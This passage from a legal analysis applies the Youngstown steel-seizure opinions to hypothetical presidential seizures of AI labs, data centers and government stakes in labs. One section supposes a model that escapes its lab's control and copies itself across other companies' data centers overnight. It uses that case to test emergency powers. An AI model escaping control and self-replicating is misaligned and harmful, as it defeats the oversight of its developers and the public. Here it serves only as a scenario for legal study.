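A president could argue that a frontier AI model differs from steel because it can itself be a weapon, for example in a cyberattack. Jackson did promise the "widest latitude" to a president commanding the instruments of national force against foreign enemies. But a president commands only the instruments that Congress has provided. A privately owned model is not one of them until the government acquires it, and the dispute is over how it may do so.

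Placing this seizure in the third zone is open to some argument, since it depends on reading the supply laws as covering AI. The result is much less doubtful, because no statute authorizes the seizure, the president has no exclusive power to carry it out, and there is no real emergency.

### Seizing a lab that disobeys a valid order

Suppose the president starts with the 1948 law. He orders copies of a model for the armed forces, gives Congress the required notice and waits. The lab refuses to deliver. Officials then take possession of its data center, pay rent for it and run it to fill the order.

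Congress granted this power, so the argument that Congress refused it does not apply. The president is in the first zone, and the lab carries the heavy burden that Jackson described.

The 1948 law is also broader than its predecessors. Clark pointed out that the 1916 and 1940 versions allowed seizure when a producer "refused" to supply the government, while the 1948 law also covers a producer that "fails" to. A lab that accepted an order but missed the deadline could therefore lose its plant. In September 1918 the government seized the Smith & Wesson gun factory after the company missed deliveries under an order only a week old. The order also doesn't have to take up the plant's whole capacity.

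The lab's best option would be to challenge the order itself by arguing that a model is not among the "articles or materials" the law covers. A similar dispute arose during the Second World War. The War Labor Disputes Act covered facilities equipped to produce "any articles or materials", and the Roosevelt administration seized properties of Montgomery Ward, a department store and mail-order company that had defied the War Labor Board. A district judge ruled against the government, but in 1945 a federal appeals court reversed him and upheld the seizure under the statute.

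If a retailer can fall within those words, a lab that delivers a model on a drive might too. But that reading came from one appeals court in wartime, and the Supreme Court read an emergency statute much more narrowly in the 2026 tariff case. If judges agreed with the lab about the wording, the president would lose the protection of the first zone. He would then be close to Truman's position, because he would have taken a plant on terms Congress had not set.

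Even a valid order would not let the president shut down the lab's research, because the law covers only production. The owners could also bring a free-speech claim, since the zones concern only the division of power between the president and Congress. A court would still very probably uphold the seizure if the order clearly fit the law, but the odds that an order for an AI model does fit are closer to even.

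### Taking data centers to stop an escaping model

In the hardest case, a lab tells the White House late one evening that a model has escaped its control and is copying itself across data centers owned by several other companies. The president orders officials to take possession of those data centers, and the next morning he asks Congress for a law. The order expires after 14 days unless Congress approves it.

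Congress did not foresee such an emergency in any of its earlier refusals. In 1947 members had strikes in mind. The power that lapsed in 1953 was for obtaining property the military needed, and the AI bills have not become law. Frankfurter's account of 1947 supports the objection. He wrote that Congress evidently assumed that industrial shutdowns do not come from nowhere, and that "danger warnings are sufficiently plain before the event" to start the legislative process. The steel strike came with such warnings, since it followed months of negotiation and the union announced it days ahead, but a model that escapes overnight may give none. Congress can hardly have decided that the president must ask it first in a crisis that leaves no time to do so.

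One reply is that a new crisis does not create a new power. In 1952 the government argued that it did, since the Korean War had begun three years after the Taft-Hartley Act. Frankfurter answered that a president may lack the authority to deal with a crisis even though the government as a whole has it, and that "The need for new legislation does not enact it."

Another reply is that Congress and the president have both had warning. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill described AI systems that could escape human control. In October 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump, in an interview with TIME, had threatened penalties for rogue AI agents. A president who knew of the danger and never asked for the power to meet it would face the same problem as Truman. Frankfurter noted that Congress gave Truman most of the authority he requested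 after the Korean War began, and that he had never requested the power to seize property.

These replies weaken the president's claim to a power, but they don't show that Congress refused it. Frankfurter's sentence means that an emergency cannot replace a statute, which is also true in the zone of twilight. And if Congress knew about the danger and did nothing, it was still silent. The zone of twilight is therefore the better classification, and the president has to show that the Constitution gives him some power to act.

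### Frankfurter's reservation and Vinson's defense

Frankfurter's opinion does not rule out such a claim. He did not consider what powers a president would have had without any legislation on the subject, "or if the seizure had been only for a short, explicitly temporary period" that ended automatically unless Congress approved. The 14-day order fits the second description almost exactly.

The word "or" matters because it means the reservation may apply even where Congress has refused the power. Frankfurter thought that Congress had withheld the seizure power in 1947 as clearly as if it had written a ban, yet he still left open the question of a short seizure. He said only that he would exceed his authority by discussing such a seizure, not that it would be lawful. The leading cases since 1952 have not settled the question.

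Vinson would have gone further. He defended a seizure with no fixed end as a way to preserve the situation until Congress acted. He complained that under the majority's "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, a president facing disaster could only send Congress a message. He thought a president should be able to act so that Congress "will have something left to act upon".

This defense is stronger for an escaping model than it was for steel. A mill that closes in a strike can reopen, but widely spread copies of a model may be impossible to recover. The automatic end also fixes a problem with Truman's approach, because opponents of the seizure would not need to pass a law over the president's veto to end it.

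The defense fits worse in another respect. Vinson relied on the fact that Truman was keeping Congress's own programs going. A president with no AI statute to carry out would have to find some other law that the seizure helped to execute.

The Supreme Court might well have upheld the 14-day order in 1952. Two more justices would have had to join the three dissenters, and Frankfurter, Clark and Burton had not ruled out such an order. Burton left open what a president could do about "an imminent invasion or threatened attack", and a model that was breaking into computer systems might count as an attack.

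Douglas would have voted against the takeover, because he thought a seizure needed Congress's approval even if it lasted "only for a week or a month".

### Whether Congress can act quickly enough

Jackson's objection to emergency powers without a statute was partly practical. He thought presidents did not need them because Congress can grant such powers with "ease, expedition and safety." Sometimes Congress had done so after a crisis began. In 1941 Roosevelt asked for authority to take foreign ships that the war had stranded in American harbors, and Congress soon provided it.

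More often, Congress had passed standby laws that a president could invoke when he needed them. In 1939 the attorney general listed 99 grants of emergency or wartime power. When Roosevelt closed the banks in March 1933, he relied on a law from 1917.

Jackson also thought the alternative was dangerous, because emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Germany's constitution after the First World War let its president suspend individual rights when public order was in danger. Governments used the power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended for good.

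If an AI emergency unfolds in hours, Congress cannot pass a law in time. Even its declaration of war on Japan came the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and it can seldom expect to move faster or with so much agreement. A standby law would be quick enough, since a president can invoke one in minutes. Jackson's reasoning therefore still holds as advice about what Congress should do beforehand, but it is less useful to a judge who must rule that night if Congress has passed nothing. Jackson seems to have seen this difficulty, writing that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

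Requiring AI companies to report on their training and safety tests would also help, because Congress would be more likely to get the advance notice that Frankfurter took for granted. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require such reports, but the government has since rescinded his order, as Lawfare notes.

The need for speed is a good reason to act before Congress can meet, but Congress could probably meet within a day or two, and the president's order lasts 14 days. An order lasting 72 hours would be easier to defend. The president would also have to show that he needed to take possession. A lab that has lost control of its model might welcome help, and the owners of the data centers might agree to switch off their machines. If everyone consents, there is no seizure. Jackson distinguished Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant partly because the owners had admitted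 that the situation was beyond their control and had all but agreed to the seizure.

A court might never decide whether the 14-day order was lawful, because the order could expire first. In the steel case, the first injunction came 22 days after the seizure. A judge could move faster, but could also refuse an injunction without ruling on the president's power. Frankfurter accepted that "a commanding public interest" can outweigh a plaintiff's right to an injunction. He still supported the injunction against Truman's seizure because Congress had already weighed the competing interests in 1947, which it has not done for an escaping model.

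The owners could sue for payment afterwards, but Black noted that earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners can recover compensation for property that officials took unlawfully. So an unlawful seizure might leave them with less than a lawful one would, unless Congress ratified it.

A court would probably tolerate the seizure for the first few days, though it could plausibly rule either way. If officials contained the model in two days but kept the data centers for the remaining 12, the president would be much more likely to lose.

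### Seizing a lab after Congress votes no

Suppose instead that Congress is writing an AI law, and a member proposes letting the president take possession of a lab in an emergency. The House debates the amendment and votes it down. Congress then passes the rest of the bill, which requires testing and lets officials block dangerous models. A few weeks later, the president seizes a lab anyway, saying that its research has become too dangerous.

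This case resembles Congress's 1947 refusal to grant seizure powers, but the evidence of what Congress intended is stronger. Frankfurter had to show that Congress had not changed its mind over the next five years, which included the start of a war. Here only weeks have passed, and the members were thinking about AI labs when they refused. The president cannot say that the danger was unforeseen or that Congress has gone along with such seizures. The new law also gives him other methods, which he has ignored.

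The president's best hope is to show that members voted no for reasons other than opposition to seizure. In 1943, after Roosevelt had seized the coal mines, Senator Tydings proposed an amendment to confirm and validate the seizure. Sponsors of the main seizure bill opposed the amendment because they thought it would cast doubt on whether the seizure was legal, and it failed. Counting that vote as a refusal would get those members' views backwards. A president could look for similar statements in the AI debate, but since the steel case, few members could confidently say that he already had the power.

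If the whole bill failed along with the amendment, the case against the president would be weaker. The lab could cite one chamber's vote but no enacted alternative, and a judge who gives weight only to enacted text might put the seizure in the zone of twilight. Even there, the president would probably lose without a sudden emergency.

Even a recent refusal might not bar a seizure in a sudden emergency. If a model escaped after the vote and the president took data centers for 72 hours, Frankfurter's reservation about short seizures might cover the action. Members who wanted to rule out even a brief emergency seizure would be wise to put that in the law. Congress could instead authorize one for a fixed number of hours, which would leave little excuse for anything longer.

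### Getting a stake and board seats under pressure

A president may be able to gain influence over a lab without seizing anything. Suppose officials hint that a lab could lose its government contracts, and its owners then agree to give the government shares and two board seats.

The administration has made comparable deals in other industries. In August 2025 it bought 433 million shares of the chipmaker Intel, as Klaassen reports. The 9.9 percent stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants the government had already promised Intel. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that such deals have routinely come with at least the appearance of coercion. Its examples include U.S. Steel, where officials had threatened to reject a foreign takeover.

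AI companies have begun to face the same question. In July, Deutscher (2026) described one possible deal in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. A few days later, PYMNTS (2026) reported in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* that Anthropic did not seem to have made a similar offer. Stan reports that when TIME asked Trump about stakes in both companies, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

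The owners' consent decides this case. Congress's refusal to let presidents take companies doesn't settle whether the government may accept shares that the owners offer, so the argument from refusal doesn't apply if the consent is real.

The government may still lack authority for the deal. According to Lawfare, it has never publicly stated its legal basis for the Defense Department's investments. Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) argues that the Intel purchase does not appear to be legal. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Congress was considering a change to the Defense Production Act to give presidents a formal legal basis for taking stakes. If Congress instead enacted the 15 percent cap in H.R. 7688, an official who used the Defense Production Act to buy a larger stake would violate an express limit, which would put the purchase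 in the third zone even though the owners had agreed to it.

Consent is harder to judge when the government applies pressure. If it threatens to stop buying from a lab, the owners still have a real choice, though perhaps an expensive one. They have much less choice if it threatens to seize the lab unless they sign. Congress's refusal to grant seizure powers would then matter again, because it would help show that officials got the agreement by threatening something the president had no power to do.

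But coercion would be hard to prove. Fortune (2026) compared government stakes in AI labs to a bailout because most of the companies were burning through billions of dollars a year. Some owners might therefore welcome the money. A company that had signed a deal would also be reluctant to sue its new shareholder. Other investors might sue, but they would have to show that the deal had caused them an injury that a court could remedy.

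How much control the government gets depends more on the terms of its stake than on the size. Porcaro notes that a nonprofit holding 26 percent of OpenAI's stock can appoint the company's entire board, so 5 percent of the shares might bring the government little influence. A veto would bring much more, and the government already has one over certain major decisions at U.S. Steel through a "golden share." With a similar right at an AI lab, officials could block the release of a model without taking possession of anything. A president who could get such a veto by agreement would have little reason to order a seizure and risk losing in court.
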